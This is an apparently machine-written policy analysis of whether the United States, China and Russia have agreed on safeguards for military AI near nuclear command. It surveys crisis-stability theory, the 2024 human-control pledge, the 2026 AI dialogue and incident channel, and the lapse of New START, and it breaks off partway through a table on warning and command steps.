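# The long-term strategic risk if nuclear-armed AI powers fail to agree on AI safeguards

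## The powers, the safeguards and the argument

Several nuclear-armed states are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces for work such as sorting intelligence, recommending targets and steering uncrewed vehicles. Some analysts and governments argue that if rivals do this without shared rules, and without a dependable way to talk to each other when an AI system goes wrong, the chance of a war neither side wants would grow over the years. Their argument does not depend on anyone giving a machine the power to launch missiles.

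The United States and China have reached limited agreement so far. In 2024 their leaders endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 their governments added a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the newer arrangements have no mechanism for enforcement or verification.

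### Which powers

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025; since updated) estimates that they had about 12,187 warheads in total at the beginning of 2026. Russia and the United States held roughly 86 per cent of these. The estimates for the three powers that matter most here are as follows.

| | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total, including retired warheads |
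|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |

The Russian and American totals each include more than 1,000 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement, so the stockpile is a better guide to what a government could use. None of the figures is exact. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, and outsiders lost the official declarations they had used to check their numbers. For example, *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts the Russian stockpile closer to 4,400 than to the 4,600 that the head of US Strategic Command gave Congress in March 2026.

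China's arsenal is growing faster than any other country's. But a Chinese stockpile of a little over 1,000 warheads in 2030 would still be only about a quarter the size of the current American or Russian one, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's annual summary, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

AI changes the ranking, making the United States and China the main pair. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison held that only these two countries had the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. They called them the two AI superpowers, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described them as "the No. 1 and the No. 2" in September 2026. Russia remains important because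 it and the United States keep nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert, ready for use at short notice.

### Nuclear command and crisis stability

A nuclear force is of little use without nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that a state uses to detect attack, decide on nuclear use and pass orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives one estimate that the American version has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Infrared satellites detect missile launches, and radars track the incoming missiles. An assessment system combines data from these two independent sources, which work by different physical principles, and reports to the president and military leaders. If the president orders nuclear use, satellites and relay aircraft help carry the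 order to bombers, submarines and missile silos.

Some of this equipment, including one group of American communications satellites, serves both nuclear and conventional forces. Analysts call this sharing entanglement, because an attack on one kind of force threatens the other. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, argued that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly reach these shared systems, and that this vulnerability raises the risk of an inadvertent nuclear war.

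Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. Kissinger and Allison recall that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American intelligence estimated that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even if an American first strike succeeded. States protect this capability by spreading their weapons among submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, so that an enemy who can destroy one part of the force still has to fear the rest.

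When both sides can retaliate after a nuclear first strike, they come closer to crisis stability, in which neither side gains by striking first, even when war looks likely. Thomas Schelling set out the theory at length in 1960. He observed that the fear of being pre-empted can itself create pressure to pre-empt, so two governments may go to war because one of them judges waiting to be riskier than attacking. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) defines a stable crisis as one in which neither side has, or *perceives*, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. Acton thought a frightened state was more likely to use a few weapons to try to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt an all-out disarming strike.

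The word "perceives" matters a good deal for AI. Cold War analysts built models around the hardness of silos and the accuracy of missiles because they could quantify them. Bad advice, misperception and poor communication also push leaders towards striking first, but the analysts had no numbers for these. Military AI affects them at least as much as it affects the hardware.

Critics have long objected that misunderstandings about who is about to attack do not cause wars. Acton grants that the main causes of war are political, and he limits his claim to what happens once relations have broken down. The same limit applies to AI, which will seldom cause a crisis but may make a bad one worse.

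### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller et al., 2008) defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant.

Escalation is deliberate when a government knows that it is escalating. Germany, for example, began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War because it hoped to strangle the British war economy.

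Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to find the act so threatening. In late 1950 United Nations forces, having expelled the North Korean army from the South, advanced into North Korea. The UN side had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had signalled its intention too subtly and did not realise that Washington had failed to understand. China sent its army in, and two more years of fighting followed. Historians long assumed that the UN approach to the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, had provoked the decision. Chinese records later suggested that the threshold was the 38th parallel, the old dividing line between the two Koreas, much further south. The commanders of 1950 had little chance of identifying a threshold that scholars needed decades and access to those records to find.

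Accidental escalation results from an event that no one with authority ordered, such as a malfunction or a navigational error. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

Threats may deter a government from escalating on purpose, but they are useless against inadvertent escalation, because the government does not know it is crossing the other side's threshold. The remedy for that is information about where each side's thresholds lie. To prevent accidents, Morgan and colleagues recommend training, clear rules of engagement and reliable equipment. The case for AI safeguards therefore rests almost wholly on inadvertent and accidental escalation, since a hotline, for example, will not stop a government that has decided on war.

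AI also makes the categories harder to apply. If an autonomous vehicle strays across a border, the escalation is accidental. If a commander approves a strike that an AI system recommended, without knowing that the target matters to the enemy's nuclear forces, the escalation is inadvertent. The other government sees only the vehicle or the strike, and may well conclude that its rival acted on purpose.

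### Arms control, confidence-building and unofficial talks

Arms control limits weapons, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict missile defences in 1972 and to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles in 1987. A confidence-building measure is a usually voluntary step, such as notification or a hotline, that makes countries less likely to misread each other but does not limit weapons. Lonergan classes the arrangements of September 2026 as confidence-building measures. In her view, they would neither restrain AI development nor change the balance of AI power between the two countries, which makes them easier to accept but also limits what they can achieve.

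Arms control for AI looks much harder. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged an absolute ban on military AI likely infeasible because the technology is so widely available and has many civilian uses. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, wrote in Mint that inspectors can count missiles and warheads, which have detectable signatures, but that counting algorithms is harder, and discerning everything a given algorithm can do is harder still. The obstacles are also political. Kang (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that China has long maintained that Washington and Moscow should cut their nuclear stockpiles substantially before asking it to accept limits.

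Governments can hold such discussions themselves or leave them to outsiders. In "Track 2" diplomacy, academics, business leaders and civil-society groups from both countries meet unofficially. They can speak freely and explore ideas their governments are not ready to endorse. Sullivan considers these meetings valuable but no substitute for even modest direct talks between governments. This seems right, since experts can suggest when one side should warn the other, but only governments can promise to give those warnings.

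### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Both sides put AI into military systems that bear on nuclear decisions.
2. This makes events easier to misread and faster to escalate.
3. Shared rules and channels would reduce that danger.
4. Governments cannot improvise those rules and channels in a crisis.
5. The danger accumulates while they are missing.

The argument depends largely on the claim that shared rules would help. If they would not, the lack of an agreement would not matter, even if military AI were as dangerous as its critics fear.

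**Adoption.** This premise is true if AI shapes what leaders believe about an attack, or what conventional forces do to targets of nuclear importance, even if AI is nowhere near having launch authority. There is little public evidence about AI in NC3 itself. Kristensen and Korda think AI clearly contributes to many such systems now, but it is assumed to be used mainly for support work such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not for targeting or crisis advice. General Anthony Cotton, a former head of US Strategic Command, said that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human "in the loop", according to the Congressional Research Service. Keeping a human in the loop satisfies the pledges that governments have made, but it does not make the premise false, because the human may be relying on what the software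 has selected.

**Misreading and speed.** People misread each other without AI, as they did in 1950. The premise holds only if AI adds more error and haste than it removes through better sensing and analysis, and it is not obvious that it will. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found Chinese experts optimistic that AI would improve the detection and tracking of military targets, but worried that relying on it would leave systems open to deceptive inputs. They most often argued that AI could increase the risk of miscalculation or escalation.

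Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that psychology and organisational behaviour will matter more than the technology. If so, the same software might be safe in one army and dangerous in another. He also argues that states with more confidence in their second-strike capability should be less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in the nuclear domain. By that reasoning, China has had the most reason to take such risks because its arsenal is by far the smallest of the three, though its current build-up should reduce that incentive.

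Shared rules can help only where the danger comes from a misunderstanding that information would clear up, and where each government believes at least some of what the other tells it. The Cold War record of confidence-building measures gives some reason for hope, but governments may also see an advantage in secrecy. MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019) quotes Kissinger telling an audience that year, "With AI, the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons." A government that takes this view will disclose little and suspect its rival of disclosing even less.

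**Improvisation.** Improvising in a crisis can work only if the preparation takes no longer than the crisis allows. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, described in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* what a working channel would involve. Both governments would first have to make their leading AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on the threshold at which one country notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff for the purpose. These steps would take time. By Sullivan's account, the single statement on human control in 2024 took more than a year to negotiate. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) urge Washington and Beijing to form a habit of talking before they need it.

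The premise would fail if leaders could manage crises through existing diplomatic channels and phone lines. According to SIPRI, India struck bases that probably had nuclear-related roles during its brief conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, yet both sides took steps to avoid escalation. One short conflict is weak evidence about AI, but nuclear-armed enemies do sometimes hold back without special rules for each new technology.

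**Accumulation** can mean that a steady yearly chance of disaster adds up over time, which requires only that the yearly chance does not dwindle towards zero. It can also mean that the yearly chance itself rises as AI spreads through the armed forces and each rival reacts to the other. This stronger claim requires competition to create new hazards faster than engineers and officers learn to control the old ones.

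Acton's account of stability suggests how fear might build up between crises. A state that expects a nuclear attack may use its weapons within minutes, raise their alert level within hours, or spend years building more of them. Acton treats these responses as the same phenomenon on different timescales. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer, and this partly prompted his decision to put missiles in Cuba. AI could have a similar effect if it made a rival's forces look more capable of a surprise attack.

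### Where the argument came from

Western scholars had proposed the remedy by 2020. *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney, 2020) suggested that the information-sharing and transparency measures of the Cold War could be a model for managing the risks of military AI. A few months later, CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) linked the limits of machine learning to inadvertent conflict and identified nuclear operations as an area of particular risk. Horowitz also cites explicitly nuclear work, including a 2020 SIPRI study of AI and nuclear risk by Vincent Boulanin and colleagues and a February 2025 CNAS report on the rivalry among the United States, China and Russia.

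In December 2021, Li Song, China's ambassador for arms control, presented the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) at a United Nations conference on conventional weapons. CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021) described it as Beijing's first position paper on regulating military AI. The paper urged major countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to prevent "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and the escalation of conflicts. It also said that weapon systems should remain under human control, that people should be able to suspend them at any time, and that technologies should not be used before they are mature.

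China's paper comes close to the premises about misreading and shared rules, but it does not mention nuclear weapons or offer any means of checking compliance. It proposes a universal regime worked out among many countries instead of an emergency line to Washington. The paper is useful as evidence mainly because in it Beijing publicly acknowledged the danger of miscalculation well before the agreements with the United States.

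Kissinger and Allison's essay, published in *Foreign Affairs* on 13 October 2023, focused on the two AI superpowers. They worried about dangers such as engineered viruses as well as the erosion of nuclear deterrence. They reasoned from the Cold War, when deadly rivals still found common interests and learned to limit themselves. They did not expect either country to give up AI, and dismissed proposals for a pause because, they argued, no great power had ever forgone a technology that a competitor might use to threaten its survival.

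They also recognised that AI differs from nuclear weapons in that private companies lead its development, its progress is hard to observe, and it moves too fast for traditional negotiations. Nuclear arms control took decades to develop, but they argued that restraints on AI had to come before states built it into their security structures. This is the most direct early argument against waiting. They proposed that Biden and Xi meet within weeks to compare their assessments of the risks, and that an advisory group of scientists and other experts from both countries prepare later rounds of talks. In the long run, they wanted an international agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

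A reply in The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* judged the plan politically unlikely to succeed, arguing that Washington would be asking Beijing to help build a regime against the spread of dangerous AI while enforcing export controls aimed at China. Beijing had already linked the two matters in its 2021 position paper, where it appealed for restraint and also called on countries to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology.

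## What Washington, Beijing and Moscow have agreed

On 15 November 2023, about a month after Kissinger and Allison published their proposal, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, near San Francisco. They agreed that their governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI, but did not promise to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons, despite hopes raised by press reports. They also agreed to restore contacts between their armed forces. Beijing had cut many of these in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

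### Geneva and the human-control pledge

The US-China AI talks opened in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after the Woodside summit. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the meeting as a mismatch. According to the paper, the United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, to discuss military uses of AI. China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade.

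Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter entry written two years later, suggests the mismatch was a little less stark, because China also sent technical agencies. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, with support from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator. Chinese officials protested against American export controls on AI chips, while the Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. Washington afterwards called the talks "candid and constructive" and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The talks produced no joint statement, project or rules.

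Geopolitechs compares Beijing's approach to AI talks with its earlier climate talks with Washington, which were partly technical and partly meant to steady the wider relationship. Beijing suspended the climate talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, a dispute unrelated to the climate. If Beijing treats AI talks the same way, it may break them off when relations turn bad, which is when a misread incident would be most dangerous.

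Diplomacy over human control of nuclear weapons proceeded separately. The United States, Britain and France had declared in 2022 that humans would stay in control of their nuclear decisions. A few days before the Geneva talks, a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to make the same declaration. In July 2024 China suspended its arms-control talks with Washington in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, and a joint statement on any nuclear issue looked unlikely.

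Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in Lima on 16 November 2024, at their last meeting while Biden was president. Each government included this in its own account of the meeting, in matching terms.

The pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government complies as long as a person gives the order. It does not cover early warning, intelligence analysis or conventional strikes, and it does not define human control. The sentence does not mention AI, but it came in a passage about AI and readers have generally taken it to apply to AI.

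MacCarthy and Schonander think the statement was not an agreement, at least in the formal sense, because neither government made its own restraint depend on the other's. Each had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge, and they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. This is persuasive, but it makes the slow pace harder to explain. If Sullivan is right that the statement took more than a year, officials must have started around the time of the Woodside summit or earlier, and they spent that year finding an occasion to say something neither side opposed. Perhaps nobody was in a hurry. Even so, a text that required both governments to change what they did would presumably take longer.

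### The lapse and the Beijing summit

The talks lapsed after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. His administration was lukewarm about restarting them, according to Geopolitechs, and its dealings with Beijing on AI centred on chip exports and access to computing power. In early September 2026, more than two years after the Geneva talks, Reuters reported that the two governments were preparing what would be their first formal talks devoted to AI since Trump's return (华侨网, *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？*, 2026).

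A commercial product seems to have ended the lull. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point in the movement to restart talks. The announcement also shaped the agenda, because the alarm in Washington was more about hackers and terrorists using powerful models than about AI giving generals bad advice.

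Trump travelled to Beijing the following month. The White House's list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), reported that the two presidents wanted "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Nuclear specialists use "strategic stability" to mean something close to crisis stability. The presidents were using it to describe the whole relationship, including trade, so it should not be read as a nuclear commitment.

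On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that the leaders had agreed to launch government-to-government talks on AI. According to Geopolitechs, the White House had made no formal announcement by then, though Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had more or less confirmed the talks in television interviews. Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices, so that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was hard to propose them to a country he was competing with.

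Neither man mentioned nuclear weapons in those remarks. The Biden administration had gone to Geneva to talk about military AI. Its successor was starting again with a different problem, keeping such models away from criminal gangs. Both governments want that, so they could agree on it more easily, but a protocol against criminals would do little by itself to prevent one army from misreading the other.

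### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, on 20 September at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents that threatened national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that experts saw room for co-operation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite American accusations that China was stealing AI technology. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave AI much less weight. Its report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), describes the meeting as a round of economic and trade consultations and mentions AI only in one sentence at the end.

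The two governments had given the subject to their economic officials, Bessent and He. Both had standing and a reason to meet often, which has some value after a gap of more than two years. But neither commands forces or runs a warning system. Bessent could agree to report a dangerous model that had escaped a laboratory, but a faulty alert inside a missile-warning centre would be a matter for the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army. The public accounts of the New York meeting mention neither institution.

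Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly and colleagues wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Within hours, the two governments published separate lists of what they had settled. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late that Friday night, Washington time, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) on Saturday. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprinted much of the American list. The entries on AI compare as follows.

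| | American list | Chinese list |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | No such entry; "AI" throughout |

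The two entries are so alike that officials probably worked from a common draft. The obvious difference is what they call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" for all of it, and by the American account Xi agreed to use the term, but China's foreign ministry did not use it the next day. The difference may only reflect taste, but it could matter later, when officials decide which events the channel is for. Nobody would ordinarily call the target-recognition software in a patrol drone superintelligent, yet a fault in it might be the kind of incident that one side ought to explain to the other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) described it as unclear at the time what kinds of incident would lead either side to use the channel.

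"By November" and "in November" look interchangeable, but they differ if the meeting never happens, a point that became relevant two months later.

Beijing said more about control than Washington did. According to the Chinese readout of the presidents' conversation, which Lonergan presents alongside the American list, the two countries can "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan sees a resemblance to the 2024 pledge, though it is faint, because the pledge was about the decision to use nuclear weapons and the readout is about AI in general. Neither country's list mentions nuclear weapons or armed forces in its entry on AI.

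Outside its eight numbered results, the Chinese ministry also reported that the two armed forces had agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". In September this was still an intention. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) treated the agreement as one of the main outcomes, though it added that the summit had brought no major breakthrough. A working line between the two militaries could well do more than the SI Dialogue to reduce the danger of an unwanted war, since their forces are the ones that would meet at sea or in the air.

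When Trump agreed to the alert system, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent was more enthusiastic. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. This was the fullest public statement of what Washington wanted from the talks, and it addressed the problem of misreading somewhat more directly than the May remarks had.

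### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, which Beijing opposed. On 20 November Bessent, who had travelled with Trump, told CNBC that the presidents had reached an understanding on military AI.

Bessent's descriptions of the agreement do not quite match. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the Reuters account carried by The Straits Times, he says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He adds that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and then that no major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved". Suppose a general approves an operation and a swarm of drones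 then picks its own targets. The operation would meet his last wording, because a person was involved in the launch, but not his first, because nobody took part in the later decisions.

The Chinese account contains none of this. According to Global Times (2026), a party-owned newspaper drawing on Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and co-ordinate more closely to guard against AI safety risks, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is Xi's view of what should happen, and it does not mention armed forces. In Beijing, human control of AI need not have a military meaning. Lonergan points out that China sees the security risks of AI partly as risks to the regime and the Communist Party, so Xi's words would apply equally to a chatbot that evaded censorship.

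Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, reported that the Chinese foreign ministry had named no limits on military systems. The Americans, it said, had not explained whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve an operation as a whole. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. VOA found that the promise to keep humans in charge did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

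Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. VOA quoted him during the same trip as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. These statements are consistent if Trump favours bilateral understandings and dislikes international bodies, but they do not confirm the specific promise that Bessent described.

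The presidents probably talked about military AI, and Xi probably raised no objection, since Bessent was on the trip and had little reason to invent the exchange. But only the American side has described the commitment, on television and in wording that changed from one sentence to the next, so there is no agreed text for Chinese officers to follow or American diplomats to cite. The Lima pledge covered far less, but it is firmer because both governments wrote it down.

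### The exchange due in November

The SI Dialogue was supposed to be close to convening by the time the leaders met in Shenzhen, but there had been few signs of this since the autumn. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, referred the question to "the competent authorities", according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* from the financial news service 华尔街见闻.

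Only one report, *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese outlet udn, gave a date for the next exchange. It said that both sides had confirmed 27 November, and that officials were preparing the agenda and list of participants through the existing channels for trade talks. It counted the September meeting between Bessent and He as the first round, and said the two men had agreed to hold the next one in the fourth quarter. That is looser than either government's published wording and would allow a meeting as late as December. Three days before the supposed date, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese financial magazine Caixin, still described the next dialogue only as set for November.

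No report of a meeting on 27 November, or on any other day that month, appears to have been published by 5 December, and neither government is known to have announced one. In early December the South China Morning Post, as relayed by The Free Press Journal, described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. It also said that Bessent and He did not seem to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen.

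Officials may have met quietly, or the date may have slipped. Washington could also argue that the deadline was met, because in its September list it promised an "exchange" by November without specifying who would take part, and the presidents did exchange views on AI on the 19th. But a conversation between presidents is hardly what the September lists led people to expect, and it would not have settled any of the technical questions.

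Both governments also agreed to establish the channel, but neither has announced that it exists. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said at a forum in Hong Kong that the two sides should put it into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. His remark suggests they had not yet done so.

Trump and Xi will have another opportunity at the G20 summit in Miami later in December, where they expect to meet for the fourth time this year. On 3 December Qiu Wenxing, the minister at the Chinese embassy in Washington, called for closer co-ordination on AI safety and said that 2027 should be a "year of implementation", according to udn's *美國會就職前 陸駐美公使：將與兩黨議員接觸 說明「為何要友好相處」*. He was speaking of the whole relationship, but the phrase suits the AI agreements. Two and a half years after Geneva, the two governments still have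 no confirmed series of meetings on AI.

### Russia and the end of New START

Russia is not part of any of these arrangements. It did not join the Lima pledge, and according to Bessent, the promise in Shenzhen was between Trump and Xi alone. Moscow's own arrangement with Washington was older and much more precise, but it has now ended.

New START came into force in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, under the treaty's own counting rules, and to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. To show that they were keeping to the limits, the two militaries accepted three kinds of openness:

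- **Inspections.** Each could make up to 18 visits a year to the other's bases, where its officers could count the warheads on a missile the inspectors had chosen.
- **Data exchanges.** Twice a year each handed over the numbers, types and locations of its treaty-limited weapons.
- **Notifications.** Each informed the other when it moved such a weapon, converted it or took it out of service. The two sides exchanged more than 20,000 of these messages.

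Most verification under New START had stopped well before the treaty expired. Inspections ceased in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation over American support for Ukraine, while promising to stay within the treaty's limits, and Washington then withheld its own data and notifications. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. The two governments reached no formal agreement on his offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump has said he wants "a new, improved and modernized" deal that includes China, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*.

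New START contained nothing about AI, and renewing it would not have restricted the software in either side's command posts. But it helped each side avoid misreading the other. When Russia moved missiles in 2015, American analysts who saw the activity from space could check it against a message from Moscow explaining it. If a program now flags similar activity as unusual, analysts have no such message to check. A separate 1988 agreement, under which the two countries announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles in advance, did not lapse with New START, so they still have some means of telling a test from an attack. China was never a party to New START, and Washington and Beijing have never had comparable verified information about each other's forces.

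New START also defined a deployed warhead exactly and specified how an inspector would count one. The documents from Lima, Washington and Shenzhen define none of their terms. This is partly because algorithms are hard to count, as Sullivan described, and partly because the United States had been negotiating with Moscow over missiles for four decades by the time New START was signed.

On 19 November 2026, a few hours after talks with Xi, Trump met Xi and Putin together in Shenzhen. The three leaders issued a declaration reaffirming that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reported that they gave no timetable for the dialogue. They also did not mention negotiations on reducing arsenals,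 which Trump has wanted since his first term and China has always refused. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and the leaders of the five nuclear powers on the UN Security Council repeated it in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and Putin soon put his nuclear forces on heightened alert. The sentence has some value, since a refusal to repeat it would have been alarming, but it does not restrain a government in the way a treaty can.

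The promise of a dialogue is newer and potentially more useful. Discussing nuclear risks does not require China to give up any weapons. Such talks could cover false alarms, shared command systems and software's role in warning. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for such agreements, told AP that the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained talks. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said afterwards that the three countries would keep co-ordinating at working level, which could at least start that process.

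### The United Nations and A Coruña

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It called for humans to keep control and oversight of such systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. More than a hundred states voted for it. Fewer than ten voted against it, including the United States and Russia, and China abstained.

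Nuclear-armed states probably do not want a majority of countries without such weapons to set terms for their command systems, which would explain the American vote and China's abstention. Washington's declared policy still opposes letting machines decide on nuclear war, and Beijing had not gone back on the Lima pledge. Abstaining was awkward for China in particular because, as Geopolitechs explains, Beijing maintains that the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI and that small groups of countries should not write the rules.

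Over three years, the United States and China stopped endorsing the documents produced by REAIM, a series of conferences on "responsible AI in the military domain". Both endorsed the call to action from the first conference, which the Netherlands held in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", which included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but China did not. At the third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the list of principles, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Russia has not endorsed any of the three documents. The Netherlands did not invite it to the first conference because of the war in Ukraine.

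In Seoul in September 2024, China declined to join some sixty countries in endorsing human control of nuclear weapons. It affirmed the principle two months later in Lima, in a joint statement with the United States. The substance had barely changed, but China was now negotiating the wording as an equal with the other AI superpower. This suggests that a bilateral text is the more promising route for these two governments, even though an accident would also affect the countries that signed in A Coruña.

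### What is agreed and what is missing

The position in early December 2026 is as follows.

| Measure | Who has agreed | Form | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-control pledge, November 2024 | United States, China | Matching wording in each government's account of a meeting | A definition of human control; any means of checking; Russia |
| SI Dialogue, September 2026 | United States, China | An entry in two separate lists of results | A published agenda; any confirmed meeting since September |
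| Incident channel, September 2026 | United States, China | The same | A definition of an incident; a threshold for reporting; confirmation that the channel exists |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | US and Chinese armed forces | A stated intention, September 2026 | The memorandum itself, which the two sides had still to conclude in September |
| Promise on major military actions, November 2026 | United States and China, by Bessent's account | Remarks on American television | A written text; Chinese confirmation; a definition of "major" |
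| Declaration on nuclear risks, November 2026 | United States, Russia, China | Joint political declaration | A timetable; an agenda; limits on weapons |
| New START, 2011–2026 | United States, Russia | Binding treaty, now expired | A successor |
| UN resolution on AI in NC3, 2025 | None of the three: the United States and Russia opposed it, China abstained | Non-binding resolution | The support of the states with the most warheads |
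| A Coruña principles, February 2026 | None of the three | Non-binding declaration | The same |

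## How AI enters nuclear warning and command

Before a leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons, satellites, software and officers determine what information the leader receives. Other people and machines must then carry out any order. The process has roughly seven steps, which overlap in practice.

| Step | What happens | Does the human-control pledge cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites pick up the heat of a launch; radars pick up objects in flight | No |
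| Warning | Software and operators decide whether the signals look like missiles, and raise the alarm | No |
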